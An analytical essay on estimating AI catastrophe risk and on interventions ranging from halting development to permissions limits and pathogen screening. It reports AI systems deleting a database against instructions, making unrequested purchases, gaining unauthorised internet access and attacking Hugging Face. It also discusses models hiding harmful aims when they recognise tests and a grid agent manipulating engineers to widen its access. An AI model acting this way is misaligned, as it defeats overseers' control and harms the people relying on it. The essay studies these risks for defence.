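In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that multiplying is sometimes clearly right, as when estimating the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thinks the skill lies in identifying the separate uncertainties in an argument without adding more. An argument about AI catastrophe has at least two, since the AI has to exist and people have to die as a result, and he considers three close to the minimum. If one fact links several stages, he would make it a premise of its own. For example, a forecaster in 2015 could have estimated how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, then added the chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

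People can also call an estimate a fallacy without showing what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky's worst example is an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, who broke the chance of success for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) into about 30 probabilities. Several commenters complained that Yudkowsky had not shown where Kaufman went wrong. One said, from memory, that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project split questions into stages all the time, apparently without harm.

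Another commenter did find a plausible error. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also have a better chance of learning to revive people. Adjusting 30 figures for possibilities like this is very hard, which is a good reason to use fewer stages.

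People who do not multiply make the opposite mistake. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 passage in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says that people tend to overestimate the chance of several things all happening, because they start from the probability of a single stage and adjust too little. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work, sounds promising but will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

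Both biases can be real because they affect different ways of thinking. Someone who reads a vivid story of an AI takeover and judges it as a whole is likely to find it too believable, while someone who fills in a table of premises may arrive at too low a probability. Kahneman also writes that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, which gives Yudkowsky some support because it would lead them to underrate a danger with many routes.

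Listing routes can also mislead. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, the forum writer TFD points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes makes almost anything look likely. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%, but a forecaster who gives each 5% will get 50%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum explicitly, and more often sees people just call a case disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

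### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

The charge came up again in 2026, after a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* lists five things that might prevent catastrophe and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have failed, as the survival-stories model does with its four layers.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
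|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly current training methods make them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog considers 2.6% a terrible risk, and he anticipated the objection that multiplying the stages misleads. He answered that his probability for each stage already assumes the earlier safeguards have failed, and that his case differs from Silver's about Trump. He argued that a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, but that even if AI systems were misaligned and gave no warning, it would be far from guaranteed that everyone would die.

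Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that intending to assume the earlier stages when estimating a later one is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his figures partly by taking "the outside view" on each step, relying on general uncertainty instead of the details of the case. Harms objects that once a forecaster has assumed several unusual events, the case is no longer a general one.

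Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out, including misuse, gradual disempowerment and a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage even though most others are aligned. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, so the omission is a serious error mainly when readers quote 2.6% alone, as if it were the total risk from AI.

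Harms's best point concerns the 60% chance of shutting AI down. For a shutdown to work, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep a powerful technology banned more or less for good. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%. Replacing 60% with 33% would raise the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. But Harms is also multiplying stages here, so the same objection applies to him. People scared enough to unite against an AI would also be more likely to keep it banned.

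He would replace the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. With fewer stages to multiply, overly cautious estimates distort the result less, but the shorter version no longer shows the reasons for the second estimate. Bentham's Bulldog could still get the same answer as before by putting the chance that people build superintelligence at 90% and the chance that it then turns out badly at 2.9%.

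The two alignment figures matter more than the number of stages. If both fell from 70% to 30%, the total would be 14%. In discussing the first figure, Harms had argued at length that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, cannot make a superintelligence safe. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog seemed to be using the term for current alignment methods in general, and Harms agreed that he had probably read it too narrowly. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog were therefore partly discussing different things, and changing how the stages are multiplied would not have resolved that.

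### When each charge holds

The charge that forecasters give timid figures holds when their answers depend on how finely the question is divided. One check is to split a stage in two. A forecaster might give a system a 50% chance of getting hold of a weapon. Asked about two steps separately, they might give it a 50% chance of finding a way to get one and a 50% chance of succeeding once it has found a way. Multiplying these gives 25%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

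Truly assuming that the earlier stages have happened matters most when estimating the last probability in a chain, which here is the probability of access to weapons. Someone who would be astonished by a system with both harmful aims and autonomy should ask what could have produced it, and whether the same cause would have made weapons easier to obtain.

Whether the missing routes make the product of the probabilities misleading depends on how people use it. An estimate of the chance that a misaligned AI kills everyone with weapons of mass destruction can leave out gradual disempowerment, but it would be wrong to present that estimate as the whole risk from AI. Carlsmith doubts that the cases his premises miss make up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

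### A common cause

Bentham's Bulldog wrote that even if things were 90% likely to go wrong at each of the five stages, the chance of all five going wrong would be only 59%. A commenter on *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objected that the errors in those 90% figures were likely to be correlated. Correlation makes little difference when the figures are this high. If the right figure for every stage is equally likely to be 98% or 82%, the average is still 90%, and the chance of all five going wrong rises only to 64%.

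Multiplying the stages can make a large difference to the estimate when each probability is low. For example, if harmful aims, autonomy and weapons access each had a 20% chance (an invented figure) and were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that we live in a bad world, where each condition has an 80% chance. Otherwise we live in a good world, where each has a 5% chance. Within either world the conditions are independent. Each condition still has a 20% chance overall:

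0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20

But the chance of all three is now

0.2 × 0.80³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.1024 + 0.0001 = 0.1025

or about 10.2%, nearly 13 times as high as before. Almost all of it comes from the bad world.

Multiplying the stages with the chain rule gives the same answer as estimating the overall risk directly, if the forecaster updates properly. Each condition that holds is evidence that the world is a dangerous one, which raises the probability of the next condition.

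| Condition | Chance of a bad world, given the conditions above | Correct figure | Figure without updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aims | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Autonomy | 80% | 65% | 20% |
| Weapons access | 98% | 79% | 20% |
| All three | | 10.2% | 0.8% |

A forecaster who saw the problem but raised the second and third figures only to 40% and 50% would get 4%, less than half the right answer. Yudkowsky warns about updating too little in this way.

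General capability plausibly affects the probability of several stages at once. A system able to plan for months would probably be better at getting hold of a weapon, and if Tarsney is right, a system that could win near-absolute power would be more likely to seek it. But capability might also help defenders, so it wouldn't necessarily raise the probability of every stage.

Hurried deployment is perhaps a clearer case. A company racing its rivals may test less carefully for harmful aims and give its systems broader permissions, and an army in a race may connect AI to its weapons sooner. A single training decision can have similar effects on a smaller scale. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks, but it may also have made these agents less likely to give up on impossible ones.

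Carlsmith suggests that very fast or concentrated progress in AI, or general incompetence in society, could link the conditions. He also suggests a different kind of link, that Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. As Carlsmith says, the difficulty of alignment does not seem to have much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well people respond to it. But someone who saw Yudkowsky proved right about one of these would have reason to trust him more on the others. Both kinds of link belong in an estimate of the risk, but people can act only on the first, for example by slowing deployment, which might make all three conditions less likely.

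### Repeated chances

All the conditions have to come together only once, and there may be many systems in which they could. Take 100 independent systems, each with an invented 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is 63%. A developer who looked at one system for one year could truthfully call the risk tiny.

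A common cause makes it more likely that several conditions hold at once, but less likely that at least one of many systems fails. If the 100 systems were identical copies that always failed together, the chance of any failure in a year would be only 0.1%, but 100 systems failing together would be much harder to contain than one. Real systems are probably neither fully independent nor certain to fail together, since companies run huge numbers of copies of a few models but give them different tasks and permissions.

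Multiplying a yearly chance over many years can also mislead. Harms imagines someone who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for 100 years, and who gives survival a modest-sounding 99% chance each year. They would conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. Here the multi-stage fallacy makes the optimistic outcome look too unlikely, because survival is the outcome divided into too many stages.

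The calculation is correct only if the risk stays at 1% each year, however many years people have already survived. But people who had lived with superintelligence until 2092 would have good evidence that it was fairly safe, and should put the risk for 2093 below 1%. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the risk over the century is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk is 1% every year. Cappelen and colleagues' warning about small yearly risks of oversight failing needs the same adjustment, unless we know the yearly risk and it stays constant.

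### The arithmetic of choosing a condition

If the conditions were independent, it would matter little which one a safeguard addressed, because halving the probability of any of them would halve the combined probability. It matters a great deal when the conditions share a common cause. The table shows how different changes affect the invented example.

| Change | Chance that all three conditions hold |
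|---|---|
| None | 10.25% |
| Halve one condition in the bad world only | 5.13% |
| Halve one condition in the good world only | 10.245% |
| Halve the chance of the bad world | 5.13% |

Halving the probability of any one of the three conditions in the bad world reduces the overall risk by the same amount. Halving one in the good world barely reduces the overall risk, even though it would look like progress to anyone counting incidents there. If the bad world is one of hurried deployment, a safety test that careful companies run and rushed companies skip will mostly reduce risk where it was already low. Reducing the hurry would help as much as halving a condition in the bad world, and would probably reduce other dangers too.

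A condition is harder to remove when it has several routes. If an AI system has two independent routes to a weapon, each with a 40% chance of success, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Closing one route lowers this to 40%, a cut of three-eighths rather than half. With five such routes, closing one lowers the chance only from 92% to 87%. Closing a route lowers the chance by more when fewer remain, and closing the last one removes access.

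These figures assume that the system tries every route and that success on one is independent of success on another. If two routes worked in exactly the same cases, perhaps because both depended on fooling the same officials, closing one would achieve nothing, since the system could use the other instead. Closing a route might also lead the system to put more effort into those that remain. Policymakers should therefore judge a barrier by how much it reduces overall access, which may be much less than the number of attempts it blocks suggests.

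The same reasoning applies to choosing between barriers, because a barrier is worth most if it still holds when the others have failed. For example, a government might have a safeguard that fails 10% of the time and be able to afford one more. The first candidate also fails 10% of the time, but it relies on the same overworked staff, so it fails in half of the cases where the existing safeguard has failed. The second is cruder and fails 20% of the time, whether or not the existing safeguard fails. Tested alone, the first looks twice as good. But adding it leaves a 5% chance that both safeguards fail, compared with 2% for the second.

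## Interventions on the AI system

People can intervene on an AI system by deciding not to build it, training it to have safe aims, or limiting what it may do once it exists.

| Intervention | Routes it covers | How it could fail | Main cost | If the system is misaligned and very capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not building it | Every route that needs such a capable system | Someone builds it anyway | Delayed benefits | Works as long as nobody builds it |
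| Safe aims | Routes in which the AI is the attacker | Training leaves harmful aims that tests miss | Research and slower releases | Has already failed |
| Limited permissions | Misalignment, malfunction and military delegation, wherever the limits apply | People relax the limits, or the system gets round them | A less useful system | Works only if the limits hold against it |

### Halting development

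Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for an international halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and they expect superintelligence built soon to escape human control and probably cause extinction. They want governments to start by building an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to monitor advanced AI development and stop it. Governments would later use it to impose a Halt, a worldwide ban on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The ban would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which could take decades.

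Building the Off Switch first makes the proposal easier to support, because someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today may still want the ability to impose one. Barnett and Scher rate the Halt against three alternatives. They use "lock-in" to mean that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
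|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project racing for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are their own judgements. The low risk of losing control under a Halt assumes the Halt lasts. Even the Halt, their favourite scenario, has a medium risk of lock-in, because an institution strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

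A halt is easier to enforce than a ban on most software because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new frontier models for about ten years and make only chips that run existing ones. People could keep using the AI they already had, so they would lose less from the pause. But governments would also have to track the training chips already in data centres.

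If nobody builds an AI system that can outthink everyone, nobody can lose control of it, misuse it or put it in charge of missiles. Halting development of such systems would do less about weaker ones, which could still contribute to the gradual build-up of harm that Kasirzadeh describes.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe step by step and marks where people could interrupt each one. Measures against a biological attack can be useful both before and after a developer releases the AI tool. Measures against a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system come mainly before the system exists; one example is halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. Most measures against a gradual loss of control have to come later, because the general ability that causes the problem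 is also what people want from AI.

The takeover pathway comes from a fictional scenario in which nobody stops the system once it is running, so it illustrates the case for acting early but is not independent evidence for it. Chin considers early action necessary but not sufficient, because many of the risks are outside developers' control.

The biggest obstacle to a halt is political. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics as obstacles even to a slowdown. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

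### Slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that efforts to prevent harm need time to catch up with what the models can do. He had become convinced of this over the previous few months. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, his reasons include the growing use of AI to develop better AI and the attack on Hugging Face.

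Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards, and that governments seek wider agreements, particularly with China. Governments might have to relax competition law so that companies could discuss safety limits. Agreements with authoritarian governments would have to address the risk of secret cheating.

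By the end of November 2026, the two leading American developers had each briefly delayed or paused some of their work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet.

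These delays are far shorter than the decades that Barnett and Scher have in mind. At the rate METR measured in the six months after August 2025, six weeks of progress would lengthen the best models' time horizon by about 40%. Anthropic's delay will slow the frontier only if its rivals do not use the time to overtake it.

How much a delay helps also depends on what people do with it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three things that safe development depends on: restraint, progress in safety research, and the ability to judge how much risk a new capability brings. (He now works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.) Amodei would use the time to improve alignment, testing, companies' operations, and methods for understanding what happens inside models. He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level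 of capability, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before deploying it or developing it further. The length of the delay would then depend on results, but this requires tests that can show whether a model is safe.

Vermeer, of RAND, objected to a shutdown because it would mean giving up AI's benefits. Amodei also takes these benefits seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

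A rough calculation shows how much the objection depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than

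30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.37 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower the probability by 3.7 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% should therefore support it only if it would remove about three-quarters of that risk, and should oppose a 20-year halt even if it removed all of it. Someone who puts the risk at 77%, the figure Soares's estimates imply for an existential catastrophe, should support the ten-year halt if it removed even a twentieth of the risk. A six-week delay needs to lower the probability by only 0.04 points.

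The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour delay, and AI's other benefits, which would favour speed. On these assumptions, Vermeer's objection is strong against a very long halt if the risk is low, but weak against the short delays that companies have tried.

### Training for safe aims

Alignment protects against an AI system that would attack people on its own initiative, and against misuse if it makes the system refuse dangerous requests. It does not prevent what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunctions, in which a system fails for reasons unrelated to its aims. For example, when users asked older GPT models about one rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

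If alignment works, it has a big advantage over restrictions, because an aligned system stays safe even if it becomes more capable or gets more freedom than anyone planned. Even partial success could matter. If a system sought power but training had made it unwilling to kill, people might lose control of their future but survive.

Developers can already train models to follow written principles and to reason about safety rules before they answer. Tests can show that a model behaves well in the situations the testers thought of, but a model hiding harmful aims would also behave well in them.

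Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims. A model with safe aims always passes a certain test, and one with harmful aims passes only if it recognises the test. If it would recognise the test 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of harmful aims from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

or about 2%. If it would recognise the test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 18%. The same result that was very reassuring about the first model says almost nothing about the second. Running the test a thousand times would not help much if the model recognised it every time for the same reason.

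This is already a practical problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI behaviour that undermines human control a major challenge to safety testing. It asks for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since such a model might hide what it can do or pretend to have safe aims. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which may make it hard for their staff to check whether the oversight works.

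Looking inside a model could provide evidence that does not depend on its behaviour, but NDTV Profit notes that the methods for this are still limited. For now, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, combines alignment with other safeguards. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It accepts that these requirements will slow its releases.

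Aligning one model well also does not make other models safe. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Users can retrain open-weight models and remove their safeguards fairly easily. Alignment therefore has to succeed for every sufficiently capable model and keep working after other people obtain the model.

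### Limiting what a system may do

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want policymakers to concentrate on what surrounds an AI system. Their framework covers the system's affordances, its permissions and its deployment context, meaning what job it does and where. If an army uses one AI to transcribe old documents and another to help choose targets, both are deployed in the same place, but only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context.

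They prefer these interventions to measuring capability because researchers have not agreed on which abilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. Abilities that are harmless separately might also be dangerous in combination, and thresholds for single abilities usually don't cover this.

In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was met if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and Google DeepMind's was met if AI had substantially sped up AI progress. A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other, and neither measures how likely people are to lose control of the model. By contrast, a power company can check today whether its AI agent is able to open a circuit breaker.

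The main rule for permissions is that a system should have only the access it needs for its task. This rule, called the principle of least privilege, has long been used in computer security. It is also the first of ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion report to the one by Casper and colleagues.

Making an agent unable to do something is a much stronger safeguard than telling it not to. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that deleted an entire database after being told not to change the code. In another case, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Both systems had enough access to take actions that their instructions ruled out.

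### An agent on the power grid

Stix and colleagues cite a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which AI systems that try to optimise energy use cause longer and longer blackouts. When people respond by buying batteries, which adds to demand, the systems hold back battery production. By 2028, some systems block all human intervention. Stix and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $2.3 trillion, assuming that 5% to 15% of American and European electricity demand went unmet for three months. They class it as a loss of control that people could eventually contain, not an extinction.

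Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to reduce waste on its grid. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks depend on the electricity, so the effects of a mistake could spread quickly, and the company should treat this as a high-stakes context. It might use the agent only to forecast demand and recommend changes.

The agent needs weather reports, meter readings and a way to send its recommendations to the control room. The company leaves out email, the open internet and the ability to rent computers because the agent does not need them. It lets the agent read data from the whole grid but not change any settings. If that proves too slow, the company could let the agent adjust one substation within a fixed range enforced by a separate device.

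Suppose the agent has learned the wrong aim, which is to lower demand by any means. If it controlled the grid directly, it could cut off a town, but under these limits it can only recommend doing so, and an engineer would probably refuse. The limits work the same way if the agent has good aims but malfunctions, so the company does not need to know which problem the agent has.

The agent could still cause harm by persuading people. It might send false forecasts that make cutting off the town look necessary, or convince a manager that it needs wider permissions. Stix and colleagues warn about such manipulation and think future systems might also find unforeseeable ways around the limits. Permissions therefore protect well against today's agents and ordinary faults, but poorly against the kind of system Soares fears.

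Some permissions are worth refusing however safe an AI system seems. Stix and colleagues would never let AI directly control nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. If every government followed that rule, AI systems would have one fewer way to use those weapons, and nobody would need to determine first whether the systems have harmful aims. An AI system might still mislead the people in charge of the weapons.

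### How commercial pressure erodes the limits

Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Suppose the engineers have approved 500 of the agent's recommendations in a row. Waiting for approval costs money, and a rival company that lets its own agent act directly can sell electricity for less. The manager might reasonably remove the approval step for small changes, and a year later for large ones.

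Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to use AI widely in high-stakes settings with broad permissions, because they will have more to gain from doing so as it improves. Limiting it may also become undesirable or too difficult. The researchers think this will probably lead to what they call a state of vulnerability, in which a single failure could cause a loss of control. People might create that state by granting permissions one at a time, or a system might gain access that nobody meant to give it.

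They advise avoiding or delaying this state for as long as possible, and relying on several layers of safeguards if it comes. They say that avoiding it forever is implausible. The advice still makes sense because a delay gives researchers more time to make misalignment and malfunctions rarer.

They also claim, less convincingly, that a loss of control would then almost certainly happen eventually, because nobody can rule out a malfunction over a system's whole working life. But most malfunctions would not cause a catastrophe, and the yearly risk could fall as people learned from smaller failures. They do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, so their argument supports limiting permissions but does not show how much danger would remain.

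Monitoring and containment can make all of these interventions more effective by revealing failures and limiting the damage, but they also have drawbacks. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### What companies and laws require

Company frameworks mostly set out what a developer must do when a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. New rules may well be better, but a company that writes its own rules can also weaken them when they become expensive to follow.

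On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, one that could rise as safety measures improved. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with evidence that people could monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but accepted that such scores do not measure whether people can control a model. It also said it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

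Legal duties on loss of control are more modest. Stix and colleagues describe the position in late 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that leading developers should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice treats it as a systemic risk that covered developers must assess and mitigate. A bill introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are.

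The effect of these duties depends partly on what counts as losing control. Read literally, the European definition could cover Operator's unwanted purchase, since the user failed to direct Operator reliably. Stix and colleagues think the term should cover only much more serious events, because otherwise it would lose its meaning. But they also say that some small failures could be early warnings of large ones. A regulator that heard only about disasters would miss these warnings, so it may be best to collect reports of minor incidents without calling them losses of control.

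Competition can weaken every intervention on the AI system at once. OpenAI says its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that companies that take more time over safety do not lose out. Such standards would reduce competitive pressure only if they also bound the developers least willing to slow down.

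## Interventions on weapons, detection and survival

A supplier of synthetic DNA might receive an order from a university, a terrorist group, or a business that an AI system has set up online. If the supplier checks what the DNA could do and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, it can refuse a dangerous order without knowing who is behind it. The main argument for interventions outside the AI system is that they work against both people and AI systems, and don't require solving alignment first.

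The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* applies this argument to the extreme case, in which people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm. They would then be safe from a misaligned superintelligence and from an obedient one belonging to a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to take over. Even models that anyone can download would no longer threaten humanity's survival, whereas aligning any one model can't remove that threat. The post discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence, though the post itself describes the task as difficult.

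Blocking a very capable system is difficult because it could look for a way around any particular barrier. Suppose there are three independent barriers, and a person has a 30% chance of getting past each one while a system has a 90% chance. The person will get past all three 2.7% of the time, and the system 73% of the time. A fourth barrier of the same kind would cut the person's chance by 70% but the system's by only 10%. Barriers that stop nearly every human attacker may therefore do little against the kind of system Soares has in mind. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that control is enough without alignment.

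Some protections work even if defenders cannot outwit the attacker. For example, halving a nuclear arsenal halves the number of warheads that an AI system could launch if it gained control of the arsenal, however clever the system is.

### Screening orders and restricting models

Harvard's Belfer Center has published a proposal that the United States require suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, verify their customers, and report those who fail the checks. Under the proposal, the government would also license sensitive laboratory equipment and record who owns it. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, support better screening and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They also want trusted experts to test these defences for weaknesses.

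Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. In May 2025 a US presidential order called for a revised national screening framework with enforceable terms. Known attempts are so rare that it is hard to measure how well screening would stop a determined attacker. After running an exercise in Munich, Severance and colleagues concluded that existing security rules are not equipped for biological threats involving AI, but that someone could intervene at several points. Their conclusion is an expert judgement about a fictional attack, so it supports having several barriers but does not show how well any of them works.

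Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block dangerous answers, or give its full abilities only to vetted users. OpenAI and Anthropic add safeguards of this kind when a model reaches their thresholds for biological risk. Refusal training is part of alignment, so if alignment fails, it also fails to protect against an AI system acting for itself.

Even against people, refusals can only remove the help that a model would otherwise give. If AI raises a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task from 20% to 28%, in line with the trial's central estimate, perfect refusals would bring it back to 20%, a cut of less than a third. Refusals would make a bigger difference if newer models give more help.

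Restricted access also loses its value over time. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, while Casper and colleagues put it at 3 to 12 months for open-weight models. Suppose a restriction keeps a dangerous ability out of public hands for nine months and a new screening system takes two years to build. If the government starts building only when the restriction begins, neither protection will be in place for 15 months. Restrictions are therefore most useful when somebody is already working on the defence that will replace them.

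### Fewer warheads and more time to decide

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would protect people better if officers also had independent sources of information and more time to question an alarm. Smaller arsenals would limit the harm even if officers believed a false alarm. Large cuts are possible, since the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But no treaty currently limits the American and Russian arsenals.

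RAND found that even detonating 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors, so further cuts to nuclear arsenals would do more to prevent mass death than extinction. They could still lower the risk of extinction a little, because a larger surviving population would be better able to withstand the next disaster. Vermeer's article in Scientific American recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, because all three make extinction less likely whether the threat comes from AI or something else.

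### Finding an outbreak and living through it

Pathogens are the only weapons of mass destruction that RAND considered a plausible extinction threat, so defences against them are especially important. One defence is surveillance, which means looking for unusual diseases in clinics, sewage, air samples and genetic data. The Belfer Center wants the United States to combine these sources in one system. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants wanted surveillance and early warning more than any other capability.

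Early detection matters because epidemics grow quickly. In the Munich scenario, which was modelled, confirmed cases rose from about 55,000 to 363,000 in four weeks. A government that responded at the start of those weeks would have faced less than a sixth as many cases as one that responded at the end. Surveillance has also worked in practice. In 2022, British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered children extra vaccine doses before doctors had seen any cases of paralysis. An engineered disease might leave less time to respond, and there might be no vaccine ready.

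People would then need other ways to protect themselves, such as good masks, cleaner indoor air and the ability to isolate. RAND's researchers saw isolation as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Stores of food and medicine, or an independent local power supply, would let more communities isolate for longer. These measures make extinction less likely even if a hostile system already has a weapon. But stored food would eventually run out if the system could keep hunting survivors for years.

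### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI nonproliferation as brittle. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and inspections, even though anyone building a bomb needed enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. A single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, leaving a society that had relied on them with little other protection.

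Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about liberty, so they set a higher bar for government action that rests on predicted harms, burdens companies instead of attackers, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. For example, the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, partly because criminals could use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Their list of policies to promote resilience has four groups. They call three of them "no regret" policies, because these should help whatever happens with AI:

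- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building up research, technical expertise in government and international cooperation;
- setting up early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks.

The remaining group of policies includes releasing open models and having several competing regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

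This strategy suits harms that people can learn from. If each attack teaches defenders enough to halve the damage from the next one, the total damage will stay below twice that of the first, however many attacks follow. But this limit doesn't help if the first attack kills everyone. The encryption example has the same weakness, because a government that relaxed its rules too early could have tightened them again.

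Narayanan and Kapoor, however, define resilience to include both recovery and making harm less likely after a shock, such as the sudden spread of a dangerous ability. Screening systems and early warning can do this before anybody dies, so the objection applies mainly to policies that depend on recovering from a catastrophe.

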